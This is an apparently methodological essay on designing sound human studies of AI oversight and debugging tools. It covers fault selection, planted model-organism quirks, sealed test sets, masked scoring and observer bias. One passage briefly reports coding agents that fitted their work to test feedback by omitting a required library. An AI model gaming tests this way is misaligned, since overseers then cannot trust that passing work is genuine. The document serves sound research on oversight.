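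*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman and Broska, 2026) distinguishes between adjusting a simulation until it resembles people and using human data to correct its estimates statistically. It shows that the second approach can give valid and more precise estimates under explicit assumptions. In a simple version, people judge a random sample of the items, a model judges all of them, and the researchers use the differences on the shared items to correct the model's average. If the model's verdicts are plentiful and their correlation with the human verdicts is $r$, adding them makes $n$ human verdicts about as informative as $n/(1-r^2)$ human verdicts alone. With $r=0.8$, 100 human verdicts would be about as informative as 278, but with $r=0.4$, only as informative as about 119. A team should therefore estimate $r$ in a pilot before it decides how many people to recruit.

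## Choosing the errors that overseers must find

Overseers can only find the errors that researchers give them. Every tool reveals some kinds of error better than others, so the researchers' choice of errors can decide the result, even if the overseers are impartial and a program does the scoring.

Suppose a debugging tool reveals 30% of the natural faults in a certain kind of model. A team pilots it on 20 such faults, and it reveals 6. The team needs 10 faults for its main study, so it keeps those 6, adds 4 of the other 14, and reports that the tool reveals 60% of faults. This can happen without cheating. Teams drop pilot faults for respectable reasons, such as that nobody found them or the explanations looked confusing, and the faults they drop for these reasons are mostly ones the tool missed.

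A control group does not solve the problem. Suppose overseers find 20% of all faults without the tool. With it, they find 80% of the faults it reveals and 20% of the rest. If the tool reveals 30% of all faults but 60% of the ten selected ones, its true benefit is $0.3\times60=18$ percentage points, but the study will measure $0.6\times60=36$. Repeating the study may not expose the error either. If whether the tool reveals a fault depends only on the fault, another team using the same ten faults will also measure 36 points. The result will fall towards 18 only to the extent that the tool's successes in the pilot were due to luck.

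### Natural faults, planted faults and faults written by outsiders

| Source of faults | Realism | Known ground truth | Room for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | High, though recorded faults may not be typical | Often incomplete, because the model may have other faults that nobody has noticed | Which data set to use, and which of its known faults |
| Planted by the team | Depends on how the team plants them | Good, if the team checks that the model really has the fault | Large, since the team chooses the kind, strength and location |
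| Written by outsiders | Often more varied, but a deliberate error may differ from an accidental one | Good, if the outsiders document each fault | Smaller, though the team writes the instructions and can discard faults |

Natural faults have usually passed through several filters before a researcher sees them. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites earlier work in which only about 3% of the deep-learning faults described on GitHub and Stack Overflow were reproducible. Even in curated collections, another team could reproduce only 52%. Faults that pass these filters may well be simpler than the rest.

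Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recorded where the faults came from in the 15 debugging studies they surveyed. Ten studies used natural artifacts in the training data, such as the newsgroup headers in the LIME experiment. Four trained the model on a small subset of the data, three added wrong labels, and three tested the model on a different kind of data than it was trained on. These counts total more than 15 because some studies used several sources.

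Five of the 15 studies used the same newsgroup collection, which is popular for this purpose because it has so many artifacts. The artifacts arose naturally, but researchers chose the collection knowing it contained them. Five successes with it are also weaker evidence than successes with five unrelated collections, because a method may work on giveaway words and punctuation but not on other faults.

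Later studies also rely on familiar material. *Sparse Feature Circuits* used gender as the cue in its test of SHIFT. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked suspicious concepts in six sessions, using the Waterbirds and MetaShift benchmarks. Waterbirds is well known for backgrounds that predict the type of bird, so some students could have known about this problem before they started.

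The survey also gives an example of a tool whose usefulness depended on the type of fault. FIND, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni developed with Lucia Specia, shows people word clouds for the features a text classifier has learned and lets them disable irrelevant ones. It worked better on conspicuous faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtle ones, such as those that arise when a classifier of product reviews is applied to a new type of product. A study with only conspicuous faults would have overstated how widely useful FIND is.

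### A random draw from a filtered list

*Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2020), a study of ordinary software, shows how easily readers can miss a filter. It evaluated Holmes, a tool that helps programmers understand why a test fails by looking for a nearly identical input that passes. For example, if a program fails on a number beginning with "0X" but accepts the same number beginning with "0x", the capital letter is a strong clue.

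The analysis covered 37 participants, most of them students. Each tried to explain six real defects, three with Holmes and three without. Participants identified the cause in 86% of cases with Holmes and 80% without it (p = 0.17). The p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.3.

In the paper's description of the design, the researchers write that they "randomly selected" the defects from one project in a public collection. In the discussion of limitations, they add that they chose only from defects that worked with the current version of Holmes and required little or no knowledge of the project. A reader who saw only the first description would think the defects were a random sample of all those in the project.

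Johnson and colleagues also provide figures for judging how much this matters. They examined 330 defects and could assess 139. They judged that the approach could produce a comparison for 99 of these and that the comparison would be helpful for 76, or 55% of the 139. Only 29 of the 76 were suitable for a quick search on an ordinary computer. If Holmes adds six points on defects like those 29 and nothing on the other 110, its average benefit is $6\times29/139$, or a little over one point. This estimate is rough, and a better version of the tool would handle more defects. But the researchers made these assessments themselves with the correct fix in front of them, which they acknowledge could introduce bias.

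The filter is appropriate for testing whether Holmes's output helps when it produces any, but not for estimating how much Holmes would help with the next defect a programmer encounters. The experiment does not show that the filter inflated the result, and even on these favourable defects the benefit was small and uncertain.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

Two studies led by Julius Adebayo tested whether explanations expose planted cues. In the first, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 participants acted as quality testers for a fictional company that sold animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions, and heat maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. One model had no planted fault, and the others had faults such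 as wrong labels in the training data or a background that predicted the breed.

| Model | Median rating with Gradient | With SmoothGrad | With Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In a separate test, the researchers put all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest, and the heat maps emphasised the backgrounds. But participants who rated a model with this fault were unsure what to conclude. Most said the heat map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. A study that used only wrong labels and showed heat maps to every participant could easily have credited the heat maps for that rejection.

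In their 2022 study, where only some participants were warned about spurious cues, Adebayo and colleagues first checked that each faulty model had learned its cue. They added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the model switched to the cue's class. They counted a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue. This check also filters the faults, but it does not use the tools under test, so it does not favour any of them.

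Before involving people, researchers scored how similar heat maps were to an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays with a hospital tag as the cue, the scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. With a blurred background as the cue, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.21. Guided Backpropagation scored highest for the tag and lowest for the blur, so a team that tested only one cue could have ranked it first or last, depending on which cue they chose.

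The heat maps also gave false alarms. When an X-ray contained the tag, heat maps from models that did not use the tag still resembled the ideal map for a faulty model, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A user who sees such a map may reject a good model.

When participants rated the dog-breed classifiers using SmoothGrad, one of the heat-map methods, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 3 for the faulty one, whether or not they had been warned. With a tool that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction, the median was 3 for both models, with or without a warning. Among participants who had not been warned, these two tools and TCAV each lowered the faulty model's median from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. The explanations therefore made unsuspecting users somewhat doubtful of the faulty model but did not lead them to reject it. The ranking tool lowered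 the sound model's rating just as much, so it did not help people tell the two models apart.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues instead that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and it proposes a score for comparing types of explanation in that setting. Such a score can show that an explanation contains information about a fault, but not that a person would notice it. For example, the 2020 heat maps emphasised the background, and people still hesitated.

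### Inserted and natural errors in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a language model that points out problems in code written by ChatGPT. They compared model-written critiques with those of paid contractors on errors from two sources.

For the first set of errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and wrote an explanation of each one. They had access to a critic model. The researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The second set consisted of natural errors from ChatGPT's normal training process. A human rater had given each of these answers a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

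Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the model's critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs, but in only 63% of comparisons on natural bugs.

Each set has its own bias. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from the same insertion process as the inserted test bugs. That similarity would raise its detection rate on those bugs, while the requirement that a critic sometimes miss the bug would lower it. The natural set includes only errors that a person had already caught, so it leaves out the ones people overlook, where a critic could help most. McAleese and colleagues say that the natural errors were typically easier for people to spot, that the inserted ones were more severe on average, and that the difference between the two is a key limitation. The 63% is probably a better guide to everyday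 errors, but neither figure comes from a random sample of ChatGPT's mistakes.

In another test, the researchers ran the critic on many answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated such answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison is uneven, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged and the critiques may have swayed the contractors. Still, it suggests that the critic could find errors missing from a set of previously detected bugs.

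### How well planted faults stand in for real ones

Software testers have studied this question for decades using mutants, which are copies of a program with a small fault added, usually by an automatic rule. They hope that a set of tests that catches many mutants will also catch real faults.

There is moderately encouraging evidence from software testing that artificial faults can stand in for real ones. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated faults, called mutants, were similar to real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Just (2024) studied 357 real faults in five programs in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* and found that tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the program the tests ran.

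But individual mutants are often poor substitutes for real faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and found a strong connection for only 9.92% of the mutants. Planted faults are also not consistently harder or easier to find than real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), eight fuzzers, which are programs that search for crashes by trying many inputs, found synthetic bugs faster than natural ones. A team therefore cannot correct for planting faults by assuming, for example, that they are slightly too easy to find.

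Planted faults may be more useful for comparing methods than for predicting success on real faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that, with the number of tests held constant, how well tests written by language models detected planted faults (mutants) was only weakly correlated with how well they detected real bugs. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the researchers compared the models' average results, though it was much weaker with a normalised version of the score.

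How researchers produce the faults also matters. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) used 851 real bugs to compare mutants written by language models with rule-based mutants. The language-model mutants had a real-bug detection rate of 76%, compared with 44% for the rule-based ones, but they also included more duplicates and more programs that would not compile. Language models might be an easy source of outside faults, provided someone checks the output.

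Deep-learning models raise a further choice, because a researcher can plant a fault in the data or training code and then train the model, or damage a model that has already been trained. Ahmed and colleagues compared both approaches with 86 real faults. Let $M$ be the set of test inputs that expose the planted fault and $F$ the set that expose the real one. Leaving aside the variation between training runs, which the researchers handled with probabilities, their two measures are

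$$\text{coupling}=\frac{|M\cap F|}{|M|},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{|M\cap F|}{|M\cup F|}$$

Faults planted before training were more realistic on both measures. For most kinds, typical coupling was between 0.5 and 0.6, but overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. If a planted fault has a coupling of 0.55 and an overlap of 0.2, about half of the inputs that expose it also expose the real fault, but these shared inputs are only 24% of those that expose the real fault. A tool can therefore do well on the planted fault and still miss most of the real fault's effects.

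Planting faults before training is slow because each fault requires training a new model. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which damaging a trained model took about 1/150 as long. The time saved gives researchers a strong incentive to use this method, even though the faults it produces are less realistic.

### Planted behaviours in language models

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, often test their tools on model organisms, which are language models trained to have an odd or harmful behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 of these. An automated investigator could identify the purpose of the extra training by comparing each model's activations with those of the original model, even on unrelated text. The paper concludes that the training leaves artificially strong traces compared with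 realistic training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that training on a single behaviour can damage a model's general abilities and make its output less natural, which also makes the model a less realistic test.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as treating false facts about baking cakes as true or bringing up submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Another language model, acting as an investigator and not told the quirk, then tried to identify it with interpretability tools.

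The results varied widely with the training method. With one tool, which answers questions about a model's activations, the investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models. The rate was 16.3% when the researchers trained a fresh model on the outputs of a model with the quirk, and 10.8% when they worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is probably the most realistic of these methods. A team's choice of how to plant the behaviour could thus determine whether it reports that the tool often succeeds or usually fails.

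A common remedy, mixing in unrelated training data, proved unreliable. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends using as much of this data as possible. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount, the quirk became harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about as easy as before in four. They recommend testing each tool on models built in many different ways. Their models were small and had harmless quirks, and no human overseers took part, so the size of these differences may not be the same when people inspect large models.

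### Drawing up the list of faults

A team should write down the population of faults its claim is about before it tries the tool on any of them. For example, "cues that users of these 40 public classifiers have reported" defines a list that someone else could reconstruct, whereas "spurious cues in image classifiers" is too vague. This narrows the claim, and a defined population of natural faults still omits those that nobody has noticed.

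The team should then draw a random sample from the list, with separate faults for the pilot and the main study. It can use the pilot to improve the instructions and the interface, but not to decide which faults count. The team can judge whether faults are too easy or too hard by testing people without the tool. If the tool does not run on a fault, the team should keep that fault in the sample and count the tool as giving no help. It can report the tool's success on the remaining faults as a second result.

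The number of faults limits what a study can show, just as the number of overseers does. For a tool that reveals about 30% of faults, a sample of 20 faults gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, and a sample of 80 would reduce it to about 10. More overseers would not help, because the uncertainty comes from which faults are in the sample. Few teams have the resources to train 80 models, but a single model can sometimes contain several faults, and different overseers can inspect different ones.

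Some of the models should have no planted fault, because otherwise an overseer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. If overseers reject 90% of faulty models and 80% of sound ones, the 10-point difference measures their ability to tell the two apart much better than the 90% alone. The team should test that the sound models do not rely on any of the cues in the study, as Adebayo and colleagues did in 2022, although no test can rule out every natural fault. If half the models are sound, the team needs about twice as many sessions to collect the same number of judgements on faulty ones.

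Someone outside the team should plant the faults, working from the written description of the population and without knowing which faults the tool displays well. They should use several methods of planting and document every fault, but keep the documentation from the team until the overseers have finished. In auditing games, for example, a separate team does this job. Outsiders need time, pay and sometimes a lot of computing power, and they may produce faults that are unrealistic or that the model never learns. So the team and the outsiders should agree beforehand on a test for acceptable faults that does not involve the tool.

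Finally, the team should publish a list of every fault it piloted, with the result, whether it kept the fault, and why. In the example at the start of this section, such a list would let a reader replace the reported 60% with 30% (6 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%). The list takes almost no work to produce, and a team can still publish it when it is too late to take any of the other precautions.

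## Building the test set and scoring results without knowing the condition

After overseers inspect and correct a model, the team has to measure whether the corrections helped. The result depends on which test items the team uses and, when an answer needs interpretation, on who scores it and what that person knows.

### Test sets built around one cue

Suppose a classifier sorts complaints to a bank into fraud and everything else. In the training data, most fraud complaints contain the phone number of the bank's fraud team, and the classifier relies on it. An overseer notices this and makes the classifier ignore all digits. To test the correction, the researchers collect fraud complaints without the number and other complaints with it, where relying on the number gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on these complaints rises from 40% to 85%.

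But the digits also included dates and sums of money, which helped the classifier with ordinary complaints. Suppose its accuracy on those falls from 92% to 88%. If the number misleads in a share $c$ of the bank's complaints, the gain on those is $g$ and the loss on the rest is $d$, accuracy in everyday use changes by

$$c\,g-(1-c)\,d$$

With $c=0.05$, $g=45$ and $d=4$, the correction lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. It raises accuracy only if the number is misleading in more than $d/(g+d)$, or about 8%, of complaints. The team's test set contains only misleading cases, so it cannot measure $d$. The balanced set in the SHIFT experiment was better in this respect because half of its biographies fitted the training pattern, but it covered only professors and nurses.

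A set of misleading cases has two other defects. First, a classifier that treated the telephone number as evidence against fraud would get every item right, although it would still depend on the number. Second, overseers do well on the test if they share the team's suspicion about the telephone number, but an overseer who found that the classifier also relied on the length of the complaint, and corrected that, might hardly improve her score.

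A test set is more useful when it has several parts and the team reports results for each part separately, because an overall average depends on how many items each part contributes.

| Part of the test set | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Cases where the cue misleads | Whether the model still depends on the cue |
| Cases where the cue points to the right answer | What the model lost by giving up the cue |
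| Cases that need something similar to the cue, such as sums of money | Damage from a correction that was too broad |
| A random sample of ordinary inputs | The net effect in everyday use, including corrections nobody anticipated |

### What overseers learn from test items and scores

An overseer can often work out the fault just by looking at the test items. If the set is full of wolves on grass and huskies on snow, the overseer can tell without any debugging tool that the model relies on the background.

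Showing the overseer test scores can do almost as much harm as showing her the test items. Suppose she can try out each correction on 200 test items. Her corrections are useless, but each one changes the model's answer on 20 items, and each change is equally likely to fix an error or introduce one. Accuracy then varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}/200$, or 2.2 percentage points. If she tries 20 corrections and keeps the best, she can expect an apparent gain of about 4.2 points, which would vanish on new items. Combining several lucky corrections would inflate the score further.

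Giving the control group the same access to scores may not solve this. If a tool lets people try 20 corrections in the time others need for five, the tool group gains about 1.6 points more from luck alone.

In studies where people judge a model's answers, information usually leaks to the overseers through feedback after each question. They learn how often the model is right and which topics it gets wrong, and this knowledge accounts for some of their later success. Bowman and colleagues, for example, showed participants the right answers. Feedback is appropriate if overseers would also get it in real use, but then it is part of the method and the claim should include it. Otherwise, the team can give feedback on separate practice questions, as Chen and colleagues did, and withhold it during the test. A leaderboard that updates after every session is also feedback, because a judge can see whether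 her average went up.

Coding agents, language models that write and run software, can also fit their work to a test. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026), in *Everything but the Software*, cite an experiment in which agents omitted or did not use a required library in seven of twelve runs with test feedback. In their own experiment, agents built a small Python program in ten steps. Hidden tests followed each step, and the agents never saw the results. The tests also checked whether earlier features still worked. At the end, the researchers gave the agents a change request they had withheld until then.

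The hidden tests were too easy for the main comparison. The researchers had decided in advance that regular sessions for tidying the code would count as useful only if they raised the share of tests passed by ten percentage points. The control group came within about three points of the maximum, so a ten-point gain was impossible. The withheld request left more room for differences. With one of the three models, agents completed it in 16 of 21 runs after sessions that only reviewed the code, and in 8 of 21 after sessions that tidied it. This was a single programming task, and the runs may not have been fully independent. Still, these results are a good reason to pilot a test set with a control group and to include some demands that nobody could have prepared for.

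### Sealing the test set

A sealed test set is one that the overseers, the people who build the tool and the people who write the instructions cannot see or query before the study ends. Someone outside the team should build it from a written description of the inputs that the claim covers. The person who plants the faults could do this, since building the misleading cases requires knowing the cue. A different person, who does not know the cue, should draw the random sample of ordinary inputs so that the fault cannot influence the selection.

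The builder freezes the test set before the first overseer starts the main study. To prove that nobody changed it later, she can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is edited. A custodian then keeps the file and, once all the overseers have submitted their final corrections, tests each corrected model once and releases all the scores together. During development, the team can use a separate set of similar items as often as it likes.

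Some items will turn out to be mislabeled or ambiguous. Someone who doesn't know how each condition performed on them should decide which to remove, and the custodian should remove them for every condition. The team should also publish the results with those items included.

The sample of ordinary inputs must be large, because side effects are usually smaller than the intended effect. If a correction changes the model's answers on 10% of ordinary inputs, the 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy is about $1.96\sqrt{0.1/n}$. This is 2 percentage points with 1,000 inputs but 4.4 with 200, which could easily hide the four-point loss in the bank example. The team should also check accuracy separately on groups of inputs that the correction could plausibly harm, and record how many sound features or correct labels the overseers removed.

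When overseers judge answers instead of correcting a model, they have to see the test questions. The custodian can still keep the questions from the people who built the tool or wrote the instructions, show each question to an overseer only once, and withhold the correct answers until the last session. The main side effect to measure here is how often overseers reject correct answers.

Sealing the test set takes an outsider's time and prevents the team from repairing a poor set halfway through. The seal also lasts for only one study, because once the team knows the scores, it may adapt the next version of its tool to them. It therefore makes sense to build twice as many items as needed and keep half sealed for the next study.

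### A pass mark that teachers knew

A program can score many outcomes by comparing a model's answers with labels. If a person has to decide what counts as correct, knowing the condition can influence her scoring even when the task leaves little room for judgement.

The phonics check, a national reading test in England, provides evidence of this on a very large scale. Since 2012, pupils aged five and six have read 20 real words and 20 invented ones aloud to their teacher, who judges which ones they read correctly. A pupil needs 32 correct words to meet the expected standard. In the first two years, teachers knew this pass mark in advance.

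Townley and Gotts (2013), in *Topic Note*, analysed the first year's results for the Department for Education. Of about 580,000 pupils, 7% scored exactly 32, while just under 2% scored 31. Reading ability could hardly produce such a jump between neighbouring scores. Officially, 58% of pupils reached the standard. Townley and Gotts estimated the figure without the spike in two ways. Drawing a smooth curve through the scores from 26 to 35 gave 54%, and predicting borderline pupils' results from their characteristics gave 46%.

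They consider the prediction statistically more robust. But it counts a borderline pupil as passing only if the predicted probability is above one half, so it could be far off if many of these pupils had probabilities slightly below that. Even by the lower estimate, about 23,000 pupils passed who would otherwise have failed.

According to the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check and national curriculum assessments at key stage 1* (2014), the spike appeared again in 2013 but not in 2014, when the department withheld the pass mark from schools until after the check. This was not a randomised experiment, but it is hard to think of another change that would have removed a spike at exactly 32. The share of pupils who passed rose from 69% to 74% between those years, so pass rates alone would not have revealed the problem.

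Whittaker, in *Phonics check needs rethink after data shows ‘something dodgy’*, reported another steep rise around the pass mark in 2016, although it was milder than in the first two years. The department still announced the mark only after the check, but Tes (2016) reported that it was 32 for the fifth year running, so teachers could presumably guess it by then.

We cannot tell from the scores how teachers produced the spike. Some may have accepted a doubtful pronunciation, which is observer bias if it was unintentional. Others may have encouraged a child to try a word again, which would have changed the child's performance. In *The experimenter as a source of bias*, Bishop suspects that most teachers were sincere and thought a small adjustment would not matter. Bishop also mentions reports that some were reluctant to label such young children as failures.

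An oversight study can also have a pass mark, for instance if an overseer passes by naming three of five faults. The scorer should not know the pass mark or score all five of an overseer's answers in a row, because the scorer would then notice when an overseer is one correct answer short of passing.

### Masked and unmasked assessors

Medicine has the best evidence on observer bias, because some clinical trials have used both masked and unmasked assessors for the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) found 21 such trials with usable data, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

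The researchers calculated two odds ratios for each trial, one from masked assessors and one from unmasked assessors. An odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio means a more effective treatment. On average, the unmasked assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the masked assessors', which made the treatments look considerably more effective.

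A few errors were enough to produce this exaggeration. In the typical trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed the difference between the two results. The same could happen in an oversight study. Suppose 100 people use a tool and 100 do not, and each writes down what is wrong with a model. A masked scorer accepts 50 answers from the tool group and 40 from the control group. An unmasked scorer accepts the same answers plus six doubtful ones from the tool group. Changing those 3% of the scores raises the tool's apparent benefit from 10 percentage points to 16.

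Unmasked assessors were more lenient than masked assessors, especially towards treated patients. They recorded 35% fewer treatment failures among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls.

Later reviews and a study of biology give a range of estimates.

| Evidence | What the researchers compared | Estimate without masking, relative to masking (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | The same patients, yes-or-no outcomes | Odds ratio multiplied by 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
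| *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* | The same patients, rating scales | Effect larger by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Pitre and colleagues | The same trials, yes-or-no outcomes | Odds ratio multiplied by 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Holman and colleagues | Matched pairs of biology studies | Effect larger by 0.29 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.55) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials of similar treatments | Odds ratio multiplied by 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

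The rating-scale figure comes from another review by Hróbjartsson's group, which *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three reviews covering 83 trials and rated certainty in the result as moderate.

Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, compared pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one masked and one not. The unmasked experiment had the larger effect in 53 of 83 pairs, and effects were on average about 27% larger without masking. The researchers extracted the effect sizes without knowing which experiments were masked. They also asked nine people to guess from the abstracts which paper in each pair had the larger effect, and found no detectable relation between the guesses and the truth. This makes it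 less likely that the choice of pairs was biased. But masked studies may differ from unmasked ones in other ways, such as how carefully the researchers work, so the 27% may not be purely observer bias.

Holman and colleagues also used a program to collect p-values from thousands of papers. Masking made no detectable difference among p-values that papers stated exactly. In a larger sample, unmasked papers had a higher share of significant results. The researchers put the difference at 0.12, or about 1.2 extra significant results per paper, but they seem to have mistaken a log-odds coefficient for a difference between proportions. Their model appears to imply a difference of only two or three percentage points.

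The main evidence against a large bias comes from Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They compared masked with unmasked trials in 142 meta-analyses. In the 46 with subjective outcomes reported by observers, unmasked assessment made no difference on average. They note that masking may matter less than people believe, but still recommend it. They also note that masked and unmasked trials could differ in other respects, and that they may have misclassified some trials. For example, they counted trials with unclear masking as unmasked, which would tend to hide a difference.

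Comparing two assessments of the same patients seems to isolate observer bias better, because the patients and the treatment are identical. However, trials that use both kinds of assessor may not be typical. The two kinds of evidence also conflict less than they appear to, because Moustgaard and colleagues' interval just reaches the 0.86 that Pitre and colleagues found.

If half the answers in an oversight study would count as correct, multiplying the odds of failure by 0.86 raises the success rate by about 4 percentage points, and multiplying them by 0.64 raises it by about 11. A team whose scorers know the condition should allow for a bias in that range, which is serious for a study designed to detect a ten-point difference.

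### Scoring written guesses and judges' errors

*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour research, lists conditions that make observations prone to bias, including a poorly defined variable, an assessment that requires judgement, and an observer with an interest in the result. All three are present when the person who built a tool decides whether an overseer's written guess "identifies the fault".

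It helps to define precisely which guesses count as correct. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. "The writing in the corner" should clearly count, and "something about the lungs" should not. "The edge of the picture" is doubtful. One workable rule is to accept a guess if a person who had never seen the model could use it to find and cover up the right part of the image. "The edge of the picture" fails that rule because it covers too much.

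It is harder to hide the condition from people who analyse why a judge reached a wrong verdict. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, four of the authors analysed the judges' errors, and they could tell debates from consultancies because a debate transcript has two debaters. This does not show that their analysis was biased. To compare causes of error between conditions, a team could give scorers only the judge's written reasons, with any mention of the number of speakers removed. If the scorers need the whole transcript, the team should use people who do not know which method it hopes will win, and treat the results as exploratory.

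For written guesses, a masked procedure could look like this:

1. The team writes the scoring rule, tries it on answers from the pilot, and fixes it before the main study starts.
2. A person who will not score anything gives every answer a random code and keeps the key. She removes names, dates, session lengths and anything else that indicates the condition or whether the answer came before or after the explanations. Hróbjartsson and colleagues did something similar when they rated the trials in their review, by blanking out the results in copies of the published reports.
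3. She also replaces phrases that reveal the tool. "The heat map lights up the corner" becomes "the corner". She logs each edit and follows the same rules in all conditions.
4. She shuffles the answers from all conditions together and repeats about one in ten under a new code, to check whether scorers are consistent with themselves.
5. Two people from outside the team score every answer independently. A third, also masked, settles disagreements.
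6. For each answer, the scorers then guess the condition and say why. They do this only after submitting all their scores, so that looking for clues cannot affect the scoring.
7. The keeper of the key locks the scores and only then reveals the conditions.

The team should report the scorers' percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa separately for each condition. High agreement does not rule out bias. In the medical trials, masked and unmasked assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, yet their results differed substantially because the disagreements tended to favour the treatment.

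Masking can fail without anyone noticing, so it is worth checking whether scorers can guess the condition. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial in which assessors' guesses about participants' groups were associated with the true groups, possibly because participants had made revealing comments. Written answers can also reveal the condition, even after editing. For example, people who used a tool that highlights image regions may write about places in the image, while people without it write about objects.

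With 200 answers divided equally between two conditions, a scorer who guesses at random has about a 95% chance of getting between 43% and 57% right. A scorer can do better than that even if the masking worked, because a tool that works improves the answers in its group, and the scorer can guess the condition from their quality. The team can check for this by looking only at answers that received the same score. If scorers can still tell the conditions apart, the wording probably gives the condition away. The scorers' stated reasons may show which phrases are responsible, and a new pair of scorers can then score the answers with those phrases removed.

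The whole procedure takes little time compared with recruiting overseers. At a minute and a half per answer, two scorers need about ten hours between them for 200 answers, plus an hour for the repeats and a few hours for the guesses. The person who prepares the material needs perhaps a day. The edits can remove too much and make a good answer vague. To check for this, someone who knows neither the condition nor the scores could compare a sample of edited answers with the originals after the scorers have finished.

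Sometimes a scorer cannot avoid recognising the condition. *EthoCRED*, a set of criteria for studies of how chemicals affect animal behaviour, does not treat such a study as automatically unreliable, and *Rigor Me This* recommends that authors explain when an experimenter could work out the condition. Authors who mask their scorers should describe how. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that all 18 trials with assessor-rated outcomes reported masking their assessors, but five did not say how. Oversight studies have an advantage over most of these trials because their raw material is often just text. If participants consent, the team can publish the edited answers, the scoring rule and both sets of scores so that others can rescore the answers.

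## What participants are told and what they expect

A masked scorer cannot remove a bias in the participants' answers. Participants usually know they are trying out a tool, often know who made it, and can guess that its makers hope it works. Experimenters' expectations can affect participants through tone of voice or extra help. Even when no experimenter is present, participants pick up cues from the invitation, the instructions and the tool itself.

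### Participants who want the study to succeed

The idea of demand characteristics comes from research on hypnosis. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes a search for a task so pointless that people who were not hypnotised would soon refuse to continue. Participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and the experimenter took their watches and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. In another version, participants followed instructions on a card to tear up each finished sheet and start the next, and they also continued for hours. These were informal trials with three or four people per group.

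Orne concluded that people want to be a "good subject". They work out what a study is for and tend to behave in ways that support it, mostly without meaning to. The procedure can reveal the purpose, as the repeated questions in the husky experiment could have done. Orne suspected that such cues have the most influence when they convey the purpose without being obvious. Participants who are fully aware of what the experimenter wants may act against those wishes to be honest.

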